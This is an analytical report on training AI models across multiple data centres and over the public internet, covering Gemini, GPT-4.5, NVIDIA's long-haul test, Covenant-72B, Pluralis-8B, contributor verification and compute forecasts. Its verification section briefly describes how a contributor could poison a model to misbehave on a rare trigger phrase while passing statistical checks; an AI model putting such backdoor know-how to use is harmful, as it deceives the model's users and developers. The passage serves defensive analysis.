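Epoch AI expects much of the compute in its 10-gigawatt design to go to RL attempts and synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. Both are easier to spread out than pretraining. Synthetic data can be even easier to spread out than RL because the model that writes it can stay the same throughout, so the machines don't need to receive new weights.

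How much of a leading laboratory's compute goes to this work is poorly known, and Epoch AI gives no figure. The best numbers describe only the split within RL. INTELLECT-2 spent 82% of its compute on generation, and Jiang and colleagues put generation at over 70% of the time in agentic RL, where a model uses tools over many turns. The share of all training compute that could move is

RL's share of training compute × generation's share of RL.

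| RL's share of training compute (assumed) | If generation is 70% of RL | If generation is 82% of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 8% |
| 50% | 35% | 41% |
| 90% | 63% | 74% |

The result depends far more on RL's share than on the split within RL, and there is no good figure for RL's share. Synthetic data would increase the share that could move.

Even a large share would not necessarily reduce the need for big sites. Pretraining comes before RL, so moving generation elsewhere does not shrink the cluster that pretraining needs. Moving it helps most if RL would otherwise outgrow a single site, or if a laboratory wants its main site free to pretrain the next model while scattered generators work on the current one.

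The trend could also reverse. If models work on tasks that take many hours, each attempt may span many updates, and staleness will grow even with perfect links. Epoch AI warns that a new training method might need more communication and favour centralised clusters again. A single large site can run every method that scattered machines can, and some that they cannot, so a developer that can get enough power in one place has a reason to build there.

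## What companies have trained across separate data centres

Google has trained leading models across several data centres since at least 2023. Its technical report *Gemini* (2023) reports that Gemini Ultra, the largest of the first Gemini models, was trained on groups of TPU chips called SuperPods in more than one data centre. Google split the model among the chips within each SuperPod and used data parallelism between SuperPods. The network between the data centres was fast enough for the copies of the model to exchange gradients at every update, as they would have in a single building.

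*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same method with newer chips. They were grouped in pods of 8,960, and the pods were again spread across several data centres. Neither description gives the distances between the data centres. A data centre can be a single building, so both runs may have stayed on one campus. Epoch AI says that Gemini 2.5's data centres were nearby buildings.

*Multi-Datacenter Training*, an outside analysis by Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), describes four Google sites that could run such jobs. Three are about 15 miles apart around Council Bluffs and Omaha, and the fourth is about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska. The analysts expected the four to form a one-gigawatt training cluster by 2026, but they don't say that any Gemini model trained there. If one did, distance was a minor obstacle, because a signal covers 15 miles of fibre in about 0.12 milliseconds and 50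 miles in 0.4 milliseconds, while one update of a large model usually takes seconds.

Failures were a bigger problem. Google raised the goodput of its largest Gemini job, meaning the share of time not lost to failures and restarts, from 85% to 97% by no longer relying on checkpoints saved to ordinary storage. Goodput doesn't include any delay from slow links making each update take longer, so it doesn't measure how much spreading the run across data centres slowed training.

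Hardware failures interrupted the Gemini 2.5 training run several times an hour. Google's elastic system lost tens of seconds each time, whereas a restart that waits for healthy machines loses ten minutes or more. At three interruptions an hour, 30-second delays would waste 2.5% of the training time, and ten-minute delays would waste half.

### GPT-4.5 and Meta's Prometheus

OpenAI has confirmed less about GPT-4.5, a large model it released in early 2025. In a podcast quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5*, Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said the model needed more compute than was available in one cluster. "We had to go to multicluster training," he said. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* says only that the model trained on "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers".

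Two clusters can stand on the same campus, so neither of OpenAI's statements proves that the run covered separate sites. Kryś and colleagues go further by listing GPT-4.5 as a run over several data centres. They may well be right, since a company that runs out of room in one cluster often needs to find power elsewhere too. But OpenAI's statements don't give the distance between the clusters, the number of sites or how the clusters exchanged results.

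Outsiders also have to infer the method. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all been trained synchronously, with every replica waiting for the others at each update. They believed developers were starting to move back to asynchronous training, which Google had used in the early 2010s. They wrote before GPT-4.5 came out, so their view isn't evidence of how that model was trained.

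A newer case is Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, which spreads hundreds of thousands of GPUs over several buildings and which Meta plans to expand to about a million. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* reports that the first stage is complete and that Meta has used it to train its new Muse-Wonder models. Each training run may have used only one building, since a cluster of that size can run several jobs at once. Salpekar and colleagues did run one job on GPUs in four Meta buildings, but that was a short test of recovery from failures.

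| Model | What the developer has confirmed | What is inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Several data centres, gradients exchanged after every update | Distances and number of sites unknown |
| Gemini 2.5 | Same method, pods of 8,960 chips | Nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI |
| GPT-4.5 | Several clusters | Separate sites inferred, method unknown |
| Meta's test model with several trillion parameters | Four buildings, about 98,000 GPUs | Short test, not a finished model |
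| Meta's Muse-Wonder models | Trained on Prometheus, according to Hardwareluxx | Whether one run used several buildings |

The confirmed cases are good evidence that synchronous training works across buildings at the largest scale, but little evidence about whether it works across sites hundreds of kilometres apart. Cursor's Composer 2 used GPUs on two continents, but only to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, while one cluster updated the weights.

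### NVIDIA's test over 1,000 kilometres

NVIDIA's *Turbocharge LLM Training Across Long-Haul Data Center Networks with NVIDIA Nemo Framework* describes the best-documented long-distance test of synchronous training. The company first trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs at an Oracle data centre in Chicago. It then trained the same model with half the GPUs in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away.

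The two sites used data parallelism, with an all-reduce in three stages:

1. The GPUs at each site add up their gradients, and each GPU ends up with the site's total for a different slice of the model.
2. The GPUs that hold the same slice at the two sites combine their totals over the long link.
3. The GPUs at each site share the finished slices with one another.

The long link therefore carries the gradient only once in each direction, however many replicas a site contains. NVIDIA also split the data into chunks and sent some of them while the GPUs did other work. Each site kept its own copy of the optimiser's state, divided among its GPUs, so this state never had to cross the link.

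Utilisation fell from 51% of the chips' peak speed at one site to 49% across two. The second figure is 96% of the first, which matches NVIDIA's claim of "over 96%" of the original throughput. NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between the sites. Light needs only 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and back through fibre, so the rest must come from indirect cable routes and network equipment. Calculations based only on the distance between sites could therefore underestimate the delay by half.

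NVIDIA doesn't give the batch size, the link's bandwidth or the length of the run, but a rough calculation shows how demanding the test was. Suppose each batch had 10 million tokens and each GPU sustained 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about half the peak speed of an H100 with 16-bit numbers. Then

time per update = (6 × 340 billion × 10 million) / (3,072 × 5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 13 seconds.

The one-way delay of about 10 milliseconds would be less than 0.1% of the time each update takes. The gradient is 5.4 terabits at 16 bits per parameter, so a link of 0.4 terabits per second would be enough if the transfer could overlap with the whole update. One pair of fibres can carry more than 100 times that rate.

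With 100 times as many GPUs and the same model and batch, each update would take about 0.13 seconds. The delay would then be about 8% of that time, and the link would have to carry 40 terabits per second. A larger model or batch would allow more time per update. The test supports Epoch AI's view that distance alone doesn't prevent synchronous training, but it used about a thousandth of the GPUs in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design.

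NVIDIA reported this result itself, and the result promotes hardware that NVIDIA sells and software that it distributes. NVIDIA compares only speed, not the quality of the finished models. The lack of a quality comparison matters less here than it would for DiLoCo, because the sites exchanged complete gradients after every update.

Training over a much slower link would need a different method. An example would be two sites 14,500 kilometres apart training a mixture-of-experts model with 32 billion parameters over a link of 25 gigabits per second.

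A signal needs at least 72 milliseconds to cover that distance, but bandwidth is the larger obstacle. A full gradient for 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each would take

32 billion × 16 bits / 25 gigabits per second ≈ 20 seconds.

If the sites exchanged full gradients after every update and waited for each exchange, each update would have to take nearly seven minutes to keep the wait below 5% of computing time. With one exchange every 100 updates, each update could take as little as four seconds. Compressing the data would lower that minimum further. Two professional sites could therefore train a model of this size together without a large dedicated network if they synchronised less often or sent less data.

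### Networks that companies are building

The industry calls connections between data centres "scale-across" networks, even when the distances are short. NVIDIA uses the term for its Spectrum-XGS equipment to mean connections longer than 500 metres, which can include those between two buildings on one campus.

WhiteFiber, a cloud company, has tested a link between two clusters of NVIDIA H200 GPUs 83 kilometres apart. StorageReview's *WhiteFiber’s Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster* gives a capacity of 111.2 terabits per second and a guaranteed round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, 8% above the physical minimum for that length of fibre. The test used only part of the fibre's available spectrum, so the capacity could grow.

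The companies describe the link's status differently. WhiteFiber's *Cross-data center networking solution* presents the figures as results of research and development, with a commercial launch still to come. StorageReview gives the target for that launch as the third quarter of 2026. DriveNets, which supplied the network, calls the link a commercial deployment that the companies have validated at production scale. The capacity and delay figures alone show only that the link works, but DriveNets also says that it benchmarked training jobs across the two sites against the same jobs at one site.

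Internet2, which runs a network for American universities and research institutes, has completed the first phase of a separate network for AI research. Internet2's *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research* reports a capacity of 57.6 terabits per second between two data centres 300 kilometres apart. Internet2 plans to raise the network's total capacity to more than 138 terabits per second.

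The table shows how long it would take to send the gradient of a model with one trillion parameters over each of these links and two hypothetical ones. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is 16 terabits. The times are calculated as if each link's full capacity were available in each direction.

| Link | Distance | Capacity | Status | Time to send 16 terabits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 25-gigabit link in the earlier example | 14,500 km | 0.025 Tbit/s | Hypothetical | 11 minutes |
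| Internet2, first phase | 300 km | 57.6 Tbit/s | Installed | 0.28 seconds |
| WhiteFiber | 83 km | 111.2 Tbit/s | Tested, commercial launch planned | 0.14 seconds |
| One link in Epoch AI's design | About 210 km | 6,000 Tbit/s | Hypothetical | 0.003 seconds |

WhiteFiber's link could support a trillion-parameter run in which the sites exchange data after every update, if each update took at least about three seconds. The model in Epoch AI's design is 72 times larger, and its gradient would take more than ten seconds to send over the same link.

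Google's Virgo network is much larger. Google Cloud says that it can link 134,000 of Google's newest training chips, with up to 47 petabits per second between the two halves of the network, or about 350 gigabits per second per chip. This is the capacity within one network fabric, the connected set of switches that serves a cluster, rather than the capacity of a long-distance link. Google Cloud also says that Virgo can expand across several data centres, but this doesn't establish that Google has trained a model that way. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data* describes Google's aim as making a whole campus work as one system.

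Epoch AI quotes Microsoft's plan for a wide-area network that would allow "large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions". The plan includes Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI says should eventually draw several gigawatts. In 2024, Patel and colleagues claimed that Microsoft and OpenAI meant to join very large campuses for training runs across the United States. Both accounts describe intentions and make it likely that Microsoft is preparing for multi-site training, but neither identifies a model that has been trained over the network.

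Zayo is building new long-distance fibre routes, with NVIDIA as a customer, but these are further from use. New fibre between data centres isn't by itself evidence of multi-site training, because companies also need it to copy data, supply reinforcement-learning generators and answer users' requests.

### Why companies still want one large campus

Tootoonchian's account of GPT-4.5 suggests that OpenAI used several clusters because none was large enough alone. He also said that the run was at the limit of what OpenAI's software could handle, and that the next tenfold increase in scale would require better fault tolerance.

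A network inside one building is already hard to keep working. In *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network* (2026), an episode of OpenAI's podcast, the engineers Greg Steinbrecher and Mark Handley describe buildings with several thousand switches and millions of optical links. When all GPUs exchange results at once, the most congested link limits the speed of the whole job, and one failed transfer can crash it. OpenAI developed a new protocol that spreads each transfer over many paths, so a fault on one path does less harm. There are usually far fewer separate routes between two distant sites.

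Each additional site also needs its own permits, utilities and construction crews. Epoch AI expects companies to accept this extra work only when they can't get enough power in one place.

That could happen often, because utilities hesitate to build power lines for a single very large customer that might go bankrupt or need less electricity than it ordered. They may prefer smaller contracts in different regions, where they could more easily find another buyer. Even the highest-capacity existing power corridors in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Companies can generate their own electricity, but as of October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than one gigawatt of off-grid power.

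Splitting a project doesn't always shorten the wait for a grid connection. Epoch AI reports that requests for 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months, and every site in its 10-gigawatt design needs at least 300 megawatts. To stay below 200 megawatts per site, a developer would need more than 50 sites.

The design depends instead on spare capacity at existing power plants. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues (2025) that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centres that agree to reduce their use for 22 hours a year. That sounds like a small sacrifice, but in a synchronous run every site has to wait for the slowest. If 23 sites reduced their power at different times, they could disrupt the run for up to

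23 × 22 = 506 hours a year,

or nearly 6% of the time. The loss would be smaller if the sites reduced power at the same time, as neighbours might during a heatwave, or if the others could continue without the affected site. Elastic training and Decoupled DiLoCo would both allow that.

A developer with one suitable campus avoids these complications and can still add a second site later. Companies are therefore likely to keep building the largest campuses they can and to link them. For a developer that already owns several large sites, the network costs little compared with the chips and allows training runs too large for any one site.

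## Training over the public internet with pooled computers

Groups that own no large campus have trained language models by pooling machines from many owners. Two start-ups, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, trained INTELLECT-1 and Consilience respectively. Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B, and Pluralis Research trained Pluralis-8B. Training compute in the table is calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens. The figures for the first three runs come from Lidin and colleagues, and a dash marks a figure missing from their comparison.

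| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | December 2024 | 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Participants | Up to 14 nodes | – | Up to 20 per round, at least 70 in all | About 60 at once, 330 in all, plus 44 company nodes |
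| Link speed | – | – | Limits of 500 Mbit/s down, 110 up | At least 200 Mbit/s down, median 703 |
| Efficiency | GPUs computing 82% of the time | – | GPUs computing 94.5% of the time | 63% of a single-site baseline |
| Entry | Vetted | Vetted | Open | Open, with hardware requirements |

The efficiency figures measure different things. Those for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B are the share of time the GPUs were not waiting for a data exchange, regardless of how efficiently they computed. The figure for Pluralis-8B compares the tokens processed with the rated speed of all the chips in the run.

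### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B is the largest of the four. Anyone could join the training without approval if they had a server with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, which rules out home users. Participants trained with SparseLoCo, the compressed form of DiLoCo described earlier. After each 20-minute round of 30 updates, every participant uploaded its compressed changes to the model to its own cloud storage. A validator, a machine that scores contributions, selected up to 20 of the uploads, and all participants then downloaded and applied them.

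Because everything passed through cloud storage, participants never had to connect to one another directly, and the validator could inspect a contribution before anyone used it. An exchange took 70 seconds on average. INTELLECT-1 had needed 8.3 minutes after every 38 minutes of computing, for a model a seventh of the size. (The 70 seconds probably required faster links than the stated limits, as the earlier calculation of download times showed.)

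The 94.5% figure also doesn't account for unused contributions. On average, 24.4 participants submitted a contribution each round and the validator accepted 16.9. The surplus was meant to ensure that a replacement was ready whenever someone dropped out. But if all participants had similar hardware, only about 65% of their machine time went into the final model.

Each participant processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, so with 20 of them the run's speed was

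20 × 192 × 2,048 × 30 / 1,270 seconds ≈ 186,000 tokens per second,

or about 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. At the average of 16.9 participants, 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 81 days.

An open run also cannot fix its schedule in advance. Fewer people joined than Lidin and colleagues had expected, so the run needed more updates to reach its token target. They therefore stopped lowering the learning rate for 13,500 updates midway through. When the loss levelled off near update 110,000, they reduced the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65, which helped.

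### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis-8B used much smaller machines. Contributors needed only one GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, because the Agora system splits the model into seven stages and compresses the traffic between them with subspace networks. Avraham and colleagues trained the model on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, from 14 May to 23 June 2026. The 330 contributor nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, since many left and came back. With about 60 connected at a time, a node stayed roughly three days on average, and one left about every 80 minutes.

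The run could absorb these losses because no worker had a fixed place in a chain. Separate programs called trainers, which need no GPU and hold no part of the model, carried the data from stage to stage. About 745 of them ran at once, and each handled one text sequence at a time:

1. The trainer looks up which workers in the first stage are available and picks the one with the least work for its measured speed.
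2. It receives that worker's activations, keeps a copy, and sends them to a worker in the second stage. It continues like this until the last stage computes the loss.
3. It sends the gradients back through the same workers in reverse order, along with the saved inputs. Each worker repeats its forward calculation and then computes the gradient for its own layers.

Each worker sends a signal every 30 seconds, so one that has left soon disappears from the list of available workers. If a worker fails in the middle of a task, the trainer retries the task and temporarily avoids that worker. A middle stage had about 15 workers, so losing one reduced that stage's capacity by around a fifteenth and left the other stages running.

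The gradients have to return to the same workers because the replicas of a stage differ slightly between averaging rounds. When Avraham and colleagues sent gradients to randomly chosen replicas in a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, the loss was about 0.4 higher after 8,000 updates, a very large gap. If the original worker has left, the trainer has to use another replica despite this mismatch.

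New nodes were a further problem because the copy of the stage they downloaded was already out of date. For its first 400 updates, a new node only received averaged parameters. For the next 100, it processed text, but its parameters still did not count towards the average. At 49 seconds per update, these 500 updates took nearly seven hours, about a tenth of a node's average stay.

Every 20 updates, the replicas of each stage averaged 5% of their parameters. Only Pluralis's own nodes computed the averages, because a contributor who left partway through would have spoiled part of the result for everyone. In the small tests, training slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of workers completed the averaging, so the software shuts down any worker that fails two rounds out of three. Around update 40,000, many contributors left at once. This disturbed the loss, which recovered within a few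 thousand updates without intervention.

The 63% efficiency figure comes from a comparison with a cluster that had low utilisation. Pluralis-8B processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its chips could theoretically perform, compared with about 6.7 for Llama 3.1 8B on a cluster of H100s. By the usual rule, 6.7 tokens correspond to a utilisation of only 32%, while NVIDIA's test across two sites reached 49%, though with a far larger model. Pluralis-8B's own utilisation was 24%, so a well-tuned cluster might get twice as much computation from chips with the same rated speed.

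Network delay seems to have mattered more than bandwidth. Contributors with the longest delays processed about 40% fewer batches than those with the shortest, while bandwidth above the required 200 megabits per second made no difference. The contributors with long delays also tended to have weaker GPUs, so delay explains only part of the gap.

Pluralis supplied a large part of the computing itself. It ran all 24 nodes in the first and last stages, with a rated speed of about 504 trillion operations per second each, and four nodes in each of the five middle stages. If those 20 had the same GPUs, the company provided

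44 × 504 / 39,749 ≈ 56%

of the run's rated speed. Nor were the contributors' machines typical home computers. The median node had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, and by late June the most common GPU was the L40S, a data-centre card. The run is good evidence that training can survive constant turnover on single-GPU machines. It is weaker evidence about what volunteers could do with PCs at home, or without a company at the centre.

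The run stayed small because it was capped at 60 contributors, although more people wanted to take part. Avraham and colleagues counted 612 internet addresses that asked to join, of which 208 got in.

### How good the models are

Lidin and colleagues used the same software to test three of the internet-trained models and several centrally trained ones. The last column shows the average across all seven of their tests. K2 is a 65-billion-parameter model from the open-source project LLM360, and the Llama 2 models come from Meta.

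| Model | Training | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 70.3 | 57.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | Central | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7 | 76.2 | 61.3 |
| Consilience | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 63.7 | 49.0 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 80.6 | 69.6 |
| K2 | Central | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 82.9 | 69.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | Central | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 84.3 | 71.3 |

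Covenant-72B does about as well as K2 with 13% less compute. This rules out a disastrous loss of quality from training over the internet, but not a smaller one. The models differ in their data, tokenisers, training recipes and number of tokens, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. Covenant-72B also finished its training on 14 billion tokens of better data, about a quarter of it instructions, which raised its scores on the harder tests. In the controlled test at 2 billion parameters, SparseLoCo needed roughly 20% more compute than ordinary training. The other differences between Covenant-72B and K2 could easily hide an effect of that size.

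The chat version of Covenant-72B scored higher than K2's on a set of competition mathematics problems (26.3 compared with 19.1) but lower on school-level word problems (63.9 compared with 79.0).

Consilience, the clearest disappointment, used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on every test. On MMLU, where each question has four possible answers, it did no better than guessing. Consilience was trained with a different method, DeMo, but its data and model size were also different, so it's impossible to tell from the scores alone what went wrong.

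Epoch AI also compares INTELLECT-1 with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which had similar training compute and came out at around the same time. INTELLECT-1 would score about the same on Epoch's combined index of benchmark results. That would suggest a small penalty, except that the Qwen model specialises in programming.

Pluralis-8B has a better-controlled but narrower comparison. Avraham and colleagues trained a reference model on a dedicated cluster with the same data, subspace compression and averaging, and its loss was slightly lower. The comparison measures the harm from unreliable and unequal machines, which was small, but not any harm from the compression. The reference run also stopped after 27,000 updates, less than half of the main run's 60,000. Pluralis-8B's final loss of 2.41 would probably have been lower if its learning rate had finished falling. The schedule covered 154,900 updates, so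 the rate was still more than 60% of its peak when training ended.

### Checking and paying strangers

A stranger may send random numbers to save on computing, copy somebody else's work, or try to damage the model. Covenant-72B relied on a system called Gauntlet, which tests whether a contribution helps:

1. The validator makes quick checks on all participants, such as whether they are online and have the current version of the model.
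2. For some of them, it measures the model's loss on a small batch of text, applies the contribution, and measures the loss again.
3. It does this with text assigned to that participant and with other text. Honest work should help more on the assigned text. If it helps more on the other text, the participant gets a negative score.
4. It combines the results with the participant's record from earlier rounds and selects the highest-ranked contributions.

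If a contribution lowers the loss by 0.010 on its assigned text and by 0.006 on other text, the participant probably trained on the right data. A copied contribution would not show this advantage, because the copier would have been assigned different text. Before averaging, the system also rescales every contribution relative to the median size, so that one very large update cannot dominate the others.

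The checks are statistical, so a patient attacker could evade them. The validator tests only some participants, using a small amount of text. A change that improved ordinary predictions but made the model misbehave on a rare phrase could pass, because the test text would almost never contain that phrase. Participants must also trust the validator, which decides whose work counts.

Pipeline training is harder to check, since a worker returns activations or gradients for a few layers rather than a complete model update. Agora checks each node's hardware, connection and identity before admitting it, and verifies that the node runs unmodified software. It also issues credentials that expire quickly, so the operator can remove a node by refusing to renew them. An earlier Pluralis run, which trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 GPUs, relied on a similar software check. Snewin,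 in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, calls such checks weak verification and says that methods that test the work itself or tolerate dishonest participants should eventually replace them. Repeating a calculation on another replica in Agora would not reliably identify dishonest work, because honest replicas also differ a little. The checkers in INTELLECT-2 avoided this problem because they had the same weights as the contributors.

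Payment is the other open problem. Contributors to Covenant-72B earned rewards for accepted work through Bittensor, a blockchain network whose members contribute computing for AI. Covenant AI published the finished model for anyone to use, so contributors cannot count on income from exclusive access to it. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) argues that volunteers will not cover training costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars unless they can earn the money back from the model's use. That requires a model that people can use only through the network, because anyone with a full copy could offer it without paying the contributors.

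Splitting the model into stages makes copying harder, but a participant could keep leaving and rejoining under new names until it had collected every stage. To prevent this, Long and colleagues change the stages over time so that those collected at different times do not work together. In a simple version, one stage doubles its outputs and the next halves its inputs, which leaves the result unchanged. Later, the two stages change the factor from 2 to 10. An attacker who combines the old first stage with the new second one then has a model that doubles the values but divides them by 10. The actual method uses random matrices instead of single numbers. It barely changed the predictions of models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, and repairing a mismatched copy took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch.

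This protects the model from contributors but not from the operator. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party possesses the full weights in Agora, yet Pluralis ran nodes in all seven stages of Pluralis-8B and stored checkpoints of each stage. Contributors still have to trust the company not to use the model without them.

### Whether internet training can catch up

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute of the largest internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year. The largest runs overall were growing fivefold a year and used about 1,000 times as much compute. If both trends continued,

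years to catch up = ln(gap) / ln(internet growth / frontier growth) = ln(1,000) / ln(20/5) ≈ 5.0.

Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which fits a roughly 2,000-fold gap in compute. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, used about 1,700 times as much compute as Consilience. The choice of gap matters much less than the growth rates, because at these rates doubling the gap adds only half a year. The last column of the table assumes that internet runs need six times as much compute for the same quality, which was Epoch AI's rough estimate for 10,000 replicas.

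| Growth of internet runs per year | Years to close a gap of 1,000 | With a sixfold replica penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 12.6 |
| 5-fold | Never | Never |

The two runs of 2026 fall well short of 20-fold annual growth. Covenant-72B used 7.9 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, whose report appeared 15 months earlier. Compute therefore grew about 5.2-fold a year, almost the same rate as at the frontier. At 20-fold annual growth, the largest run in March 2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. Pluralis-8B used less compute than INTELLECT-1, though it was meant to test small machines, not to set a record.

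Two runs are too few to establish a growth rate, and INTELLECT-1 may have been unusually large for its time. A single big project could also restore the trend, but measured from INTELLECT-1, returning to it by December 2026 would require a completed run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 50 times the compute of Covenant-72B. The early growth was also easier to achieve because it started from so little compute. A 600,000-fold rise to at most 6 × 10²³ FLOP implies a start at 10¹⁸ FLOP or less, which one of Covenant-72B's GPUs could do in about half an hour.

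Epoch AI expects compute, more than bandwidth, to limit these projects, and uses two older networks to judge how much they could gather. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulate proteins on their own computers, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. Over 100 days this comes to

2.43 × 10¹⁸ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

about as much as GPT-4's training used. Kryś and colleagues warn against carrying such a figure straight over to AI, because training is a very different kind of work. At Pluralis-8B's utilisation of 24%, the same rated speed would yield about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or ten times Covenant-72B. On the other hand, GPUs have become much faster. Folding@home needed about 280,000 of them, along with 4.8 million ordinary processors, while some 6,700 L40S cards have the same rated speed, though for less precise arithmetic.

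Bitcoin shows how much scattered owners have invested in computing hardware when the rewards were good. Epoch AI values the network's mining equipment at about $30 billion, enough to build a one-gigawatt AI site that could carry out a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though the mining machines themselves can't train language models. Kryś and colleagues estimate that start-ups in decentralised training had raised about $145 million by 2025, roughly half a percent of the value of Bitcoin's equipment. Bitcoin is therefore a reasonable upper bound on investment in pooled training if somebody solves the payment problem, but it is a poor guide to what volunteers will give for free.

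From the two comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that the networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, which would allow runs with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute, and that the current rate of growth could last three to six years. These estimates are inconsistent, because at 20-fold growth a year, a 50-fold increase in compute takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. By then the gap to the frontier would have shrunk from 1,000-fold to about 20-fold at best, and it would widen again once growth slowed. On these figures, Epoch AI's main conclusion, that internet runs won't reach the frontier this decade, looks rather safer than the catch-up date alone suggests.

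The article also seems to overstate its starting point, the effective speed of the network that trained Covenant-72B. It gives 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, 1/300 of a leading data centre's speed. The run's settings imply 8 × 10¹⁶, less than 1/3,000 of the data centre's speed. The lower figure also agrees better with the estimate that reaching Folding@home's peak would take 30-fold growth.

Even runs far behind the frontier matter for regulation. Kryś and colleagues point out that many proposed rules assume that large training runs take place in a few visible data centres. Such rules cover a run less well when its machines belong to many owners in different countries, and nobody may be able to shut it down. The runs so far would have been easier to stop. Pluralis could have ended Pluralis-8B by switching off its own nodes, and Covenant-72B depended on a validator and a commercial storage service.

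## How compute enters capability forecasts and what limits it

Forecasts of AI capability usually start from the compute of the largest training run. Internet runs are still far too small to set that figure, so it depends on what one company can bring together:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × length of run.

Electric power limits the number of chips, because a site can run only as many as its supply allows. Forecasters then multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how much better methods get out of each operation:

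effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency.

A method that reaches the same loss with half the operations doubles effective compute, just as doubling the number of chips would. The last step in the forecast is a rule that converts effective compute into a capability, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete.

### From power to training compute

The chips in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt network have a combined peak speed of about 2 × 10²² operations a second. With the earlier design's 30% utilisation and 100 days, that gives

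2 × 10²² × 0.3 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The first number can be checked against the largest operating site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. In late 2026, Epoch AI's database listed the site at 1,475,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). One H100e is hardware with the peak speed of one NVIDIA H100, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so the site peaks at 3 × 10²¹ operations a second. Its computing equipment can draw 1,246 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads add about 30% across the sites in the database, which would bring the total to 1.6 gigawatts. Ten gigawatts of the same hardware would reach 1.8 × 10²² operations a second, close to the figure for the network.

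By the same formula, Colossus 2 alone could perform about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, roughly 15 times the compute used to train Grok 4. That assumes one training run uses the entire site, which SpaceXAI shares with Anthropic and Cursor.

A gigawatt will buy more compute in later years. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, the 2024 report by Epoch AI, starts from Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 GPUs needed 1,700 watts each with all supporting equipment, or 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. The report expects chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double the gain, and runs to last three times as long:

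27 megawatts × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 gigawatts.

That is six or seven times as much compute per gigawatt as in the 10-gigawatt design. The 2030 run would last more than 200 days instead of 100, on chips more than twice as efficient, with utilisation nearer 40%. If developers kept to 100 days, the same amount of compute would need about 12 gigawatts.

### The binding constraint

The scarcest input, whether power, chips, data or money, limits the size of a training run and is called the binding constraint. More of the other inputs doesn't allow a larger run until that constraint is relaxed, and then the run can grow only until another input becomes the limit.

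The 2024 report estimated what each input would allow by 2030.

| Input | Assumed supply | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power over many US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency wall | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

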